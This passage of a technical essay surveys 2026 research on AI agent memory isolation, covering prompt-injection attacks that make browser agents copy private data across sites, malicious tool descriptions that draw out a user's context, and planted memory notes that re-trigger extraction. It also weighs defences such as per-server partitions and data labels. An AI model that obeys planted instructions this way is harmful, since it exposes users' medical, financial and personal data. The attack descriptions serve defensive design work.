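Agentic browsers offer the most direct evidence because they add a model to a system whose separation already worked. The University of Washington explains that in an ordinary browser, a person who wants to use a bank account number from one tab in another has to copy it over. A browser's agent can read both pages and copy the number itself.

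In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven such browsers in January and February 2026. They set up pages about a fictional Alice on two domains and asked each agent questions about the pages. Four agents read embedded frames from another site: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't read embedded frames, even from the same site.

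An attacker can exploit this access with a prompt injection that tells the agent to copy one site's content into a form on another. The attack succeeded on Atlas in Agent Mode, both from the outer page and from a frame inside it, so a malicious advert could steal from the page that displays it. The other three agents had the required access, but their models refused the researchers' deliberately simple injection. The same-origin policy still restricted scripts, but the attack did not need a script, so protection between sites in these browsers was only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

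Chat history also mixed information from different sites. When the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, it listed seven, gathered from earlier conversations and pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a false page could have added an animal to the list without any prompt injection. They also describe, but did not test, a more serious version in which the agent reads a fake bank's website and later gives the user that site's phone number as the real bank's.

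Atlas could see only the active tab, but one of its replies suggested that the user could get around this by describing each tab in the chat and then asking about both. This worked unreliably because Atlas confused the tabs. Still, it shows how a shared chat can undo a limit on what the agent reads at one time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry data from one page to another. In their main test, the agent first handled private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did an ordinary task on a second page, such as a Reddit thread or a Google form, where an attacker had planted instructions. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data to the second page in 99 of 150 runs. For BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 3% for a staff portal paired with Reddit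 to 100% for most private pages paired with Google Forms. A run counted only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so these figures leave out partial leaks.

Wang and colleagues also ran tests without an attacker. BrowserOS copied private data every time the second page displayed the private one in a frame and the user asked for a summary of everything on the page, but never when the agent visited the two pages one after the other.

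That last result is the best evidence that a shared context can be safe, since the agent had read the private data and did not disclose it. However, the second task gave the agent no reason to use that data. Some tasks do, such as ordering food that suits a diagnosis, and agents in the AgentCIScope tests often leaked protected facts when a task required them to share some of what they had read.

### What a malicious tool can draw out

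A tool server can get a user's memories without access to the memory store if the model puts them in a tool call. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ContextLeak* that a tool's name and description can be enough to make a model do this. They trained a language model to write descriptions that make a malicious tool look like the natural choice for a task and the contents of the context look like information the tool needs.

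The tests of the malicious tools used 200 simulated users whose agents ran a small open model. When the attack aimed to steal the user's request, the agent chose the malicious tool 92% of the time and passed on the request almost word for word. When it aimed to steal the list of installed tools, the agent chose the malicious tool 86% of the time, and those calls included 65% of the tool names on average. The attack worked less often on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases and then handed over most of the targeted text.

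In these tests, only the tool list persisted from one task to the next. Jia and colleagues expect the attack to work on stored memories too, but did not test this. A partition would limit the loss to the memories the host had loaded. Four detectors missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions, which contain no obvious instructions. The host could inspect what the model sends to each tool, but legitimate tools often need some of the same information.

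Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, attacked memory that the host had separated by user. That separation stops one user from searching another's memories, but it doesn't stop a malicious tool from extracting them when the victim's own agent calls it. In the systems they studied, the host searches memory again after each tool reply, using the reply as the search text, so the tool can influence which memories enter the context. Planted instructions then make the agent send those memories back to the tool in its next call.

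The main tests used a store of 200 medical records and an agent running GPT-5-mini:

| How often the user's requests called the malicious tool | Share of records extracted |
|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, with ordinary questions afterwards in the same sessions | 47.0% |
| once, with 200 ordinary questions afterwards in new sessions | 76.5% |

The last attack succeeded after one call because it planted a note in persistent memory. When a later question retrieved the note, the agent called the malicious tool again. The questions were on the topic the note was written to match, but the attack still extracted 42.0% of the records when the questions were much less similar. On two commercial agent-building platforms, Dify and Coze, the three versions of the attack extracted between 29.5% and 67.5%. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced the 80.0% to 32.5%, and a model that filtered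 tool replies reduced it to 54.0%.

A partition for each tool should work much better against this attack than a partition for each user. If the malicious tool provided weather forecasts, its replies could retrieve only memories in the weather partition. The planted note would also stay there, so it couldn't restart the attack in a session unrelated to the weather. Gao and colleagues recommend a similar measure, restricting each tool to the records it has permission to receive, but they did not test it. The protection would fail once a task opened the weather and calendar partitions together, because the weather tool could then draw on both.

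### Tools that share everything

All of this assumes that a tool can't read another partition's files. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that current agents often fail to prevent this. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, and programs exchange data through explicit channels. Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent in four open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw.

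The study found "no deliberate isolation policy" between tools in any of the hosts it examined. When an agent calls several tools in turn, all the results go into one context, where one tool's output can influence how the agent uses the next. The only separation was accidental, for instance when a host shortened a long context by summarising it.

The researchers then ran 16 kinds of attack and counted each as successful if it worked within three attempts. On all four agents, one user could extract another user's data. One add-on could read another's private log, and a tool call could write directly to the agent's memory, on every agent except IronClaw, where those tests did not apply. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which restricts the agent to protect the rest of the computer. The sandbox blocked several attacks on the computer but didn't separate the add-ons inside it from one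 another.

These results are for recommended default settings and don't cover hosted coding assistants, which usually restrict tools more tightly. But they show that a host can't create partitions just by putting the clinic's notes and the shop's notes in different folders. If any tool can open both folders, the separation depends on the model never using that tool to open both.

Common benchmarks can also miss leaks between sessions because they usually reset the agent's context between tasks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines data isolation as a check on every tool call that the system permits information from each source in the call to go to each recipient. In the paper's example of a leak, a cooking assistant learns one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session.

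A memory reset would also hide the diagnosis crossing between partitions. In the meal order, a test might flag the wording of the search at step 2, but a test that began at step 5 with an empty memory would find nothing wrong. A benchmark would need at least three sessions with the same memory to detect the crossing. The first would store a fact in one partition, the second would open that partition and another together, and the third would open only the other partition so the test could check for the fact. Neither Wang and colleagues' test nor ContextLeak includes that third session.

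### One partition per context

The simplest remedy is to open one partition at a time and start a new context for the next. The same limit has to apply to tool calls. If the host opened only the clinic's partition but let the model contact the shop, the model could still send the diagnosis to the shop in a search and get it back in the reply. Trail of Bits' rule, which restricts where an agent can send data after reading from a site, would prevent this.

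Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly suggest a separate agent for each origin. The chat history, conversation summaries and working files would need to be separated too. If all of these were separated, no planted instruction could make the agent reveal another partition's memories, because the model would never have them.

This comes closest to how a browser works, and it shares the browser's weakness that users can carry information between partitions themselves. Someone who types "I have coeliac disease" into the shop's session has put the diagnosis in the shop's partition. That may be a good choice, but the host can't remove the diagnosis from there by closing the clinic's partition.

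### Separate contexts with narrow messages

When a task needs both servers, the host could run two contexts and pass a small message between them. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output, much as operating systems do for programs. They did not build this, but IsolateGPT's fixed message formats are an early version of it.

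For the meal order, the model in the clinic's context could fill in one field, *diet*, with one of eight permitted values, such as "gluten-free" or "no restriction". Ordinary code would check the value and put it in the shop's context. The model there would never see the clinic's letter, so it couldn't mention the diagnosis in a search. The code would also reject a planted instruction, because it isn't one of the eight values.

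The size of the field limits how much can leak. A field with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so $n$ messages carry at most

$$n \log_2 k$$

bits. With eight values, that is three bits per message. An attacker who controlled the clinic's context could still encode a nine-digit patient number in a series of false dietary settings, but it would take ten messages. This is the same trick as sending an identifier through a browser's shared connection limit. The host could prevent it by asking the user before changing the setting, which few people would need to do often.

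The limit holds only while the fields stay narrow. If the developer adds a free-text *notes* field, the clinic's context can put the whole letter in it. A narrow field can also carry a false value. If the clinic's context wrongly reports "no restriction", the shop's context can't detect the error. Still, this is the most promising of the three remedies for tasks that need only a few predictable facts from another partition, because the host can enforce the limit without relying on the model to withhold the rest.

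### Labels that follow the data

The last remedy lets the model read several partitions and checks what it sends. Wang and colleagues built one such system, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page, and gives the model's output the labels of the data that went into it. If the agent tries to write labelled data to a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

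In tests, this reduced unauthorised copying to zero. BrowserOS took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant drop in tasks completed. These are good results for a system that doesn't require closed partitions, but the tests covered data moving between pages, not notes the agent stored for later sessions.

The meal order shows what could go wrong with stored notes. Suppose the user approves the search for coeliac bread. The shop's page then repeats the search, and SOPGuard labels the page's text as the shop's, since that is where the agent read it. A note based on the page would lose the clinic's label, much as an agent's summary can disguise where a claim came from. To prevent this, the host could give a reply the labels of the request that produced it:

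$$L(\text{reply}) = \{\text{shop}\} \cup L(\text{request}).$$

The note would then still count as clinic information a month later. But so would everything in the reply, including the price of the bread, and the labels would soon spread to most of the shop's partition.

*SPIDES* (2026), a system of labels for browser agents, challenges the use of origins as the boundary. In one of its examples, a task requires the agent to copy a product's name from one site to another. This is harmless, but SOPGuard's rule would interrupt it. In another, planted instructions direct the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile on the same site. SOPGuard's rule would allow this because both fields have the same origin. *SPIDES* also tracks whether untrusted instructions have entered the context. It lets the agent type the address into the profile but blocks the action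 that would complete the disclosure.

### What a partition stops and what it delays

A closed partition makes some harms impossible, provided no other copy of its contents exists. The letter to the employer can't reveal a diagnosis stored only in the clinic's closed partition, even if the model is careless or an attacker controls every word of the user's mail. The planted preference also can't have any effect while the shop's partition is closed. Relying on the model's judgement can't guarantee this, however good that judgement becomes.

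For tasks that open several partitions, the host can only delay the harm unless it also restricts what passes between them. Suppose one session in 20 opens the clinic's partition with the shop's, and in one in ten of those sessions the model saves the diagnosis under the shop. If $q$ is the first probability and $c$ the second, and sessions are independent, the average wait until the diagnosis crosses is

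$$\frac{1}{qc} = \frac{1}{0.05 \times 0.1} = 200 \text{ sessions}.$$

Someone who used the assistant three times a day would reach that in a little over two months. It would take longer with a model less likely to carry information between partitions, which would lower $c$, or with a host that opened partitions together less often, which would lower $q$. But the assistant may keep its memory for years, and once the diagnosis has crossed over, every later session with the shop starts with it in the context.

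A poisoned memory can have a delayed effect in the same way. The planted preference does nothing while the assistant only orders groceries, but it can change the assistant's behavior the first time the user asks the assistant to email a shop receipt. The partition is already open by then, so the host would have to block that email's recipient or keep the preference out of the context.

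## What partitioned memory costs in usefulness

When partitioning stops a browser from reusing a cached file, the browser can download it again. But an agent may have no other source for a fact stored in a partition it can't open, and it may not notice that anything is missing.

### Four costs

A closed partition can cost the user something in four ways:

- The agent doesn't recall a fact that would have helped. The three-server assistant orders ordinary bread because the diagnosis is in the clinic's partition.
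- The agent asks for something the user has already told it, such as the date of the follow-up appointment.
- Two partitions hold copies of the same fact, and only one copy is current. The user moves house and gives the shop the new address, but the clinic's partition still has the old one.
- The host interrupts the user to ask whether it may open another partition.

A designer can often trade one of these drawbacks for another. A prompt takes a few seconds but may save the user from repeating a fact, and asking a question twice is much better than placing a wrong order.

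Conflicting copies are harder to avoid. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that agents sharing one store can overwrite each other's entries or read stale ones, while separate stores become inconsistent unless something synchronises them. But to synchronise two partitions, the host has to move facts between them, which partitioning is meant to prevent.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested what agents do when they find both old and new copies of a fact. Each customer support, IT operations or personal-assistant task depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund, that the user had since changed. When the memory system searched past sessions by meaning, agents completed between 30% and 95% of these tasks, depending on the model and the kind of work. With a store that overwrote the old value, they completed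 70% to 100%. An assistant that opened the clinic's and the shop's partitions together would also have to work out which of the two addresses was current.

### A simple model of the trade

Let $a$ be the share of requests that need a stored fact, $b$ the share of those facts that lie in a closed partition, and $v$ the average loss when the fact is missing. The partition then costs, per request,

$$a \, b \, v.$$

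If it also prevents $\ell$ leaks per request, and the average leak does harm $h$, it is worth having when

$$\ell h > a b v.$$

The numbers in the following example are all invented. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, 400 of them need a stored fact, and each missing fact costs the user two minutes. With one shared memory, the assistant would leak something 10 times. Each row after the first splits the partitions of the row above it:

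| Partition key | Needed facts in a closed partition | Requests affected | Time lost | Leaks avoided | Time lost per additional leak avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (one shared memory) | 0% | 0 | 0 min | 0 | – |
| project | 10% | 40 | 80 min | 6 | 13 min |
| project and server | 25% | 100 | 200 min | 8 | 60 min |
| project, server and task | 60% | 240 | 480 min | 9 | 280 min |

Someone who would give up half an hour to prevent an average leak should partition only by project. If they would give up two hours, they should also add the server, but not the task, to the partition key.

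A finer key can never lower $b$. A fact that was in another partition before a split is still in another one afterwards, and some facts the host could open before are now in another partition too. How much $b$ rises depends on where the split falls. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) compared several ways of dividing memories of long conversations, using questions with known evidence. Dividing them at random lost the most evidence, and grouping them by similarity lost less. A method that learned its groups came close to one that used the known evidence to draw them. But the learned method was designed to preserve useful evidence, and a partition meant to prevent leaks might divide the memories quite differently.

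The average $v$ also hides a lot. Suppose one missing fact in 100 results in food the user can't eat, and the user would give up five hours to avoid that. The average loss becomes

$$0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 300 \approx 5 \text{ minutes},$$

which more than doubles the cost of every partition in the table. A host could reduce the total considerably by dealing with a few dangerous omissions, such as allergies and medicines, and leaving the rest alone.

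### How often one task needs another's memory

Nobody seems to have measured $b$ for a person's own assistant, but several 2026 studies bear on parts of the model.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory that helps with one question also helps with others. The study used 295 questions and 1,889 memories, each the record of an agent's visit to one web page. A model answered a question with and without a given memory, with the rest of the context unchanged. Adding a memory that contained the answer raised accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0%. Averaged over memories, this gain was 33 percentage points larger than the gain on similar questions that the same memory didn't answer.

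Of the 165 memories that answered any of the 75 questions suitable for this analysis, 119 answered exactly one. If personal memories were like this, a partition would make the agent only slightly less useful, as long as the host kept each fact with the task that needed it.

The coeliac diagnosis, by contrast, matters for every grocery order, restaurant booking and dinner invitation. The study also excluded questions whose answers appeared on more than eight pages, so it favoured narrow facts, although the pattern held when the researchers raised the limit to 32. A project's budget recorded on a web page is also a different kind of memory from a fact about a person.

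The same study suggests that a shared memory would often have failed too. The best search method placed only 40% of the answer-bearing memories in its top ten results (chance would have placed about 1%). Agents also ignore facts they have. In Mishra and Mishra's tests with changed facts, the search put the correct value in front of the agent in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. The model therefore needs another term, $r$, for the chance that a shared memory would have supplied the fact and the agent would have used it:

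$$a \, b \, r \, v.$$

If $r$ is one half, the 200 minutes in the example become 100. The user loses the other 100 minutes with or without the partition.

Mishra and Mishra also give some idea of $v$. In the main pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact. With memory, they completed between 55% and 100% of the simplest such tasks. These results can't be used to estimate $a$, because the researchers deliberately made half of all tasks depend on memory.

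A shared memory can also be a poor standard of comparison because it can lose evidence or make it hard to find. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a plain search of the unedited conversation history, using three benchmarks and three models. The memory systems did better in only 9 of the 99 comparisons. Some had lost the evidence when they condensed the history. Others had kept it but scattered it over several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that a search no longer found it. A partition that keeps original records could therefore be more useful than a shared store of summaries. But partitioning can also scatter evidence, and an agent can't answer a question that needs two facts if either one is in a closed partition.

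### Methods transfer better than details

The evidence favours some sharing of procedural memory. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories taken only from other kinds of programming task. When these memories were short general lessons, a GPT-5-mini agent's average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points.

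Detailed records of earlier work transferred less well than general lessons. They raised the average score by about one point but lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks, in one case from 66.7% to 58.3%. In one failure, the agent copied a command from an old task, but the command didn't work with the new task's software version. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit from the general lessons. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as checking the required output format and writing a quick test.

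*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports a similar result for two users whose tasks had little in common. Procedures learned from one user's tasks moderately improved the agent's work for the other. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still an open question which memories will transfer.

A host could share a lesson such as "check the delivery date before paying" across partitions without disclosing anything about the user. Sharing lessons does risk poisoning, because a false one would reach every task. Shared lessons would need the owner's approval or a check like ZoneClaw's gatekeeper.

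Within a project, keeping other material out can help. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the project mostly determines what an agent should read, so a host can choose the material once and reuse it. Agents with Memorix solved 64.6% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 59.6% for the best system that searched for material each time and 44.4% with no memory.

They also tested documentation for the wrong version of a software library. On tasks using the library Torch, agents solved 75.6% with the right documentation, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with the wrong version. For work like this, $b$ is probably small, and a memory from elsewhere may do more harm than good. The result may not carry over to a personal assistant, because its errands share facts about one person.

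### Headings in the prompt

The closest direct evidence on dividing one user's memories comes from *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on PersistBench's leakage and helpful-memory cases, with the same memories arranged in different ways.

The ordinary arrangement was a plain list. In the first alternative, a model sorted the memories under 11 fixed headings, such as health, employment and finance. In the second, it could add up to two headings of its own, such as "family". The researchers also tried a filter that showed the model only memories closely resembling the request, and an instruction to ignore memories unless the task clearly needed them. The averages were:

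| What the model received | Leakage cases failed | Helpful-memory cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| headings the model could add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| only memories very similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| plain list with the restrictive instruction | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Fixed headings cut leakage by 5.7 percentage points on average, and flexible headings cut it by 8.8. Flexible headings reduced leakage in every model, while fixed headings made it slightly worse in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small rise in helpful-memory failures with fixed headings could be due to chance, since there were only 100 such cases per model.

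**None of these arrangements is an enforced partition.** With headings, the model still reads every memory and may use any of them, so the 20.7% doesn't show how often a closed partition would withhold something helpful. The similarity filter does withhold memories, but it selects them by wording rather than by a partition key. Its 71.3% failure rate is a reason for caution about strict filtering, but it doesn't estimate how often partitions by server or project would fail.

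The restrictive instruction prevented almost as much leakage as the filter and lost far fewer helpful memories, although the model could still see everything. Adding flexible headings to the instruction improved both figures slightly, to 25.4% and 30.7%. These results weaken the case for an enforced partition, at least where the only harm is a worse answer to the user. A failure rate of about a quarter is much harder to accept where an attacker is involved or the text goes to someone else.

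In one case, a marketing strategist whose sister had died in a collision with a truck asked for a plan to launch a fast delivery service. With the plain list, the model's plan mentioned the user's "personal connection to road safety". With headings, it used only the user's job.

In the other case, a landlord who believed in quickly getting rid of "underperforming" tenants asked how to argue for ending a church's support for a single mother. The memory of that belief was under finance, but the request compared the church's fund to an investment portfolio, and the model applied the landlord's business attitudes to the fund. A host that opened only one heading would have prevented this if it had classified the request as a church matter, but not if it had taken the investment language literally and opened finance.

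Sorting can also go wrong before the request arrives. In one case, the classifier put a friend's stroke under the user's own health. If the categories are only headings, the model can still read the entry and notice whose stroke it was. An enforced partition would hide the entry from conversations about the friend and include it whenever the user asked about their own health. Sorting hundreds of memories collected over several years could be harder than sorting the few in each test case.

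### When separation helps the work

Some of the best results for separation come from single jobs divided among several workers. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) contains 800 such jobs of about ten steps each. In one comparison, every worker received the earlier results its step required, and the researchers varied whether it also saw the other workers' material.

They measured the share of steps completed correctly. They also tested isolation by giving a worker one unsuitable item, such as an outdated result or one from the wrong branch of the job, and checking whether it could still complete a step it had completed before:

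| Kind of work | Steps completed, required results only | Steps completed, everything shared | Isolation tests passed, required results only | Isolation tests passed, everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| using tools | 74.6% | 86.9% | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| changing code | 77.1% | 61.7% | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| searching documents | 63.6% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 80.6% |

Sharing everything helped with tools but made workers more likely to act on the wrong item. With code, workers that shared everything completed fewer steps but finished 16% of whole jobs, compared with none when they saw only the required results. With document searches, sharing increased both the steps completed and the whole jobs finished. Sharing also used about 37% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), or 672,000 per job instead of 489,000.

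The comparison favours separation in one respect, because the designers knew exactly which results each step needed and gave them to the worker. A host with partitioned memory rarely knows this. Even so, workers given only the required results completed fewer steps in two of the three kinds of work.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *HyMem*, found a clearer advantage in long research tasks. An ordinary agent puts its plan, searches, failed attempts and tool results into one growing context. HyMem separates them:

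1. A planner keeps the goal, the established facts and the questions still open.
2. For each search or other tool task, HyMem starts an executor with a new context. The executor reads the raw results and sends back only the findings, sources and remaining gaps.
3. Difficult analysis takes place in another temporary context, which returns a conclusion and the supporting facts.
4. HyMem discards the temporary contexts and periodically condenses what the planner needs to remember.

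With DeepSeek-V4, HyMem solved 66.7% of tasks on GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with 60.6% for the best competing method. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents, HyMem solved 61.3%, compared with 56.6% for an agent with one context. Nearly all of that gain came from the hardest questions, where the score rose from 14% to 30%, while the score on easy questions fell from 94% to 90%.

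The smaller Qwen3-32B did better with HyMem on GAIA but worse on BrowseComp-Plus, where its score fell from 32.0% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that it was less able to follow the system's instructions and return reliable results in the required format.

HyMem's design resembles the narrow messages between the clinic's and the shop's contexts, and its results suggest that this arrangement needn't make an agent less capable. But HyMem separates the parts of one task, and its planner can request anything it needs, so it doesn't test what happens when last month's memory is in a partition the planner can't open. The messages and condensed notes matter as much as the separation. When the researchers removed the component that maintains those notes, the score fell by 9 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 18.6 on GAIA (the latter with Qwen3-32B).

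### Ways to recover some usefulness

The simplest way to relax partitioning is to add a small shared profile that every partition can read. It could contain the user's language, preferred units, usual delivery day and preference for morning appointments. In the invented example, if 30 of the 100 missing facts under the project-and-server key were in the profile, the time lost would fall from 200 minutes to 140. Memorix has a similar feature that lets several projects share a set of general guidance while keeping their other material separate.

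The profile should stay small, because every task can read every entry. *Learning to Share* (2026) found that selective sharing also helps agents working in parallel on one task. A shared memory that admitted only some intermediate results balanced accuracy and speed better than memories that chose what to admit in other ways. For a personal profile, the user should approve each entry. Otherwise, a shop could plant a "preference" that every later task would read.

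Deciding which facts are harmless is difficult. "Gluten-free products only" would fix the food order, but in a shared profile it would also be in the context for the letter to the employer. In MemJoin's cases, several ordinary facts together revealed a counselling appointment, which shows that a host can't tell which facts are harmless by checking entries one at a time.

The second option is a join that the owner approves. The assistant could request permission to use the clinic's dietary advice for one grocery order, much as an embedded service can request its cookies through the Storage Access API. Suppose the host prompts the user for 60 of the 100 missing facts, but also prompts 140 times for facts that wouldn't have helped. At 10 seconds each, the 200 prompts take about 33 minutes, and the user loses another 80 minutes to the 40 facts the host missed. The total of 113 minutes is still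 much less than 200, though it leaves out any slowdown of the kind IsolateGPT showed.

The host needs some indication that a useful fact exists before it can ask about it. It could show the model a list of headings from closed partitions, such as "clinic: dietary advice", without the entries. When the model orders food, that heading would indicate that it might be missing something. The headings themselves reveal a little information, so the host would have to keep them out of messages to outside servers.

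A joined fact should also keep its source and date. These would help the agent choose between an old address and a new one, and might make it more willing to act. In a small test by Mishra and Mishra, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full record of earlier sessions and quoted the right refund amounts, but sometimes declined to pay them. It objected that the changes traced back only to its own earlier messages, which repeated what the user had said. This caution may well be sensible, but an agent that received a fact from another partition without its source or date would have even less reason to trust it.

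The third option is to let a task read another partition without writing to it. Suppose a session reads the partitions in $R$ and can save notes only to those in $W$, which is part of $R$. As before, $F(p)$ is the set of servers whose information partition $p$ might contain. After the session, for every $p$ in $W$,

$$F_{\text{new}}(p) = \bigcup_{q \in R} F(q),$$

and every other partition stays as it was. For the food order, $R$ would contain the clinic and the shop, and $W$ only the shop. A line planted in the shop's catalogue couldn't reach the clinic's partition, but the diagnosis could still end up in the shop's.

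If the host saves nothing from the session, $W$ is empty and the diagnosis can't spread through memory in either direction. But the assistant also forgets which gluten-free bread the user liked, and the host still has to restrict outgoing messages.

Placeholders could also work for facts that the model only needs to copy. *MemPrivacy* (2026) describes a system that replaces private values with type labels before they reach a model in the cloud, then restores the values on the user's device. The assistant could put a placeholder for the home address in an order form without receiving the address itself. This wouldn't work for the diagnosis, because the label "health condition" isn't enough information to choose which bread to buy.

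For the three-server assistant, starting from one partition per server, the three main options compare as follows:

| Change | Food order | Letter to the employer | Line planted by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared profile | correct if the profile says "gluten-free products only" | could mention the diet, and still lacks the appointment date | can't enter the profile without the user's approval |
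| approved join | correct if the host asks and the user agrees | can receive only the date | reaches the letter only if the user joins the shop's partition to mail |
| reading without writing | correct, but the diagnosis may appear in a search | has the date and the diagnosis in context | can't alter the clinic's memory, but can affect the letter if the mail task reads the shop's partition |

The approved join does best on the letter because it moves only one fact. The profile suits facts that many tasks need, because the user doesn't have to approve them each time. Reading without writing protects the stored memories, but it does little to stop the model from disclosing what it reads.

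### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the partition while keeping the agent and its personal memories the same. A useful experiment would follow people's assistants for several weeks and compare one shared memory, headings in the prompt, and enforced partitions by server and by project. It should also include random partitions of the same sizes, because a smaller store can be easier to search, as Liu found with separate session stores. Without the random partitions, we couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the partition key or from having less to search.

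The researchers would need to report wrong actions separately from repeated questions, because an average success rate would treat getting the wrong bread the same as asking again for an appointment date. They would also need to count prompts, conflicting copies and leaks to outside recipients, then repeat the comparison with a shared profile and approved joins.

A company that runs an assistant with shared memory could estimate $a$ and $b$ without partitioning that memory. For each request, its software could record which memories affected the answer and which partition each would fall in under several possible keys. This would resemble Chromium's measurements of cache misses, though it is harder to tell whether a memory affected an answer than whether a browser used a cached file. To check whether the answers got worse, the company could rerun a sample of requests with individual memories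 removed, as Yang, Yan and colleagues did with their web pages.
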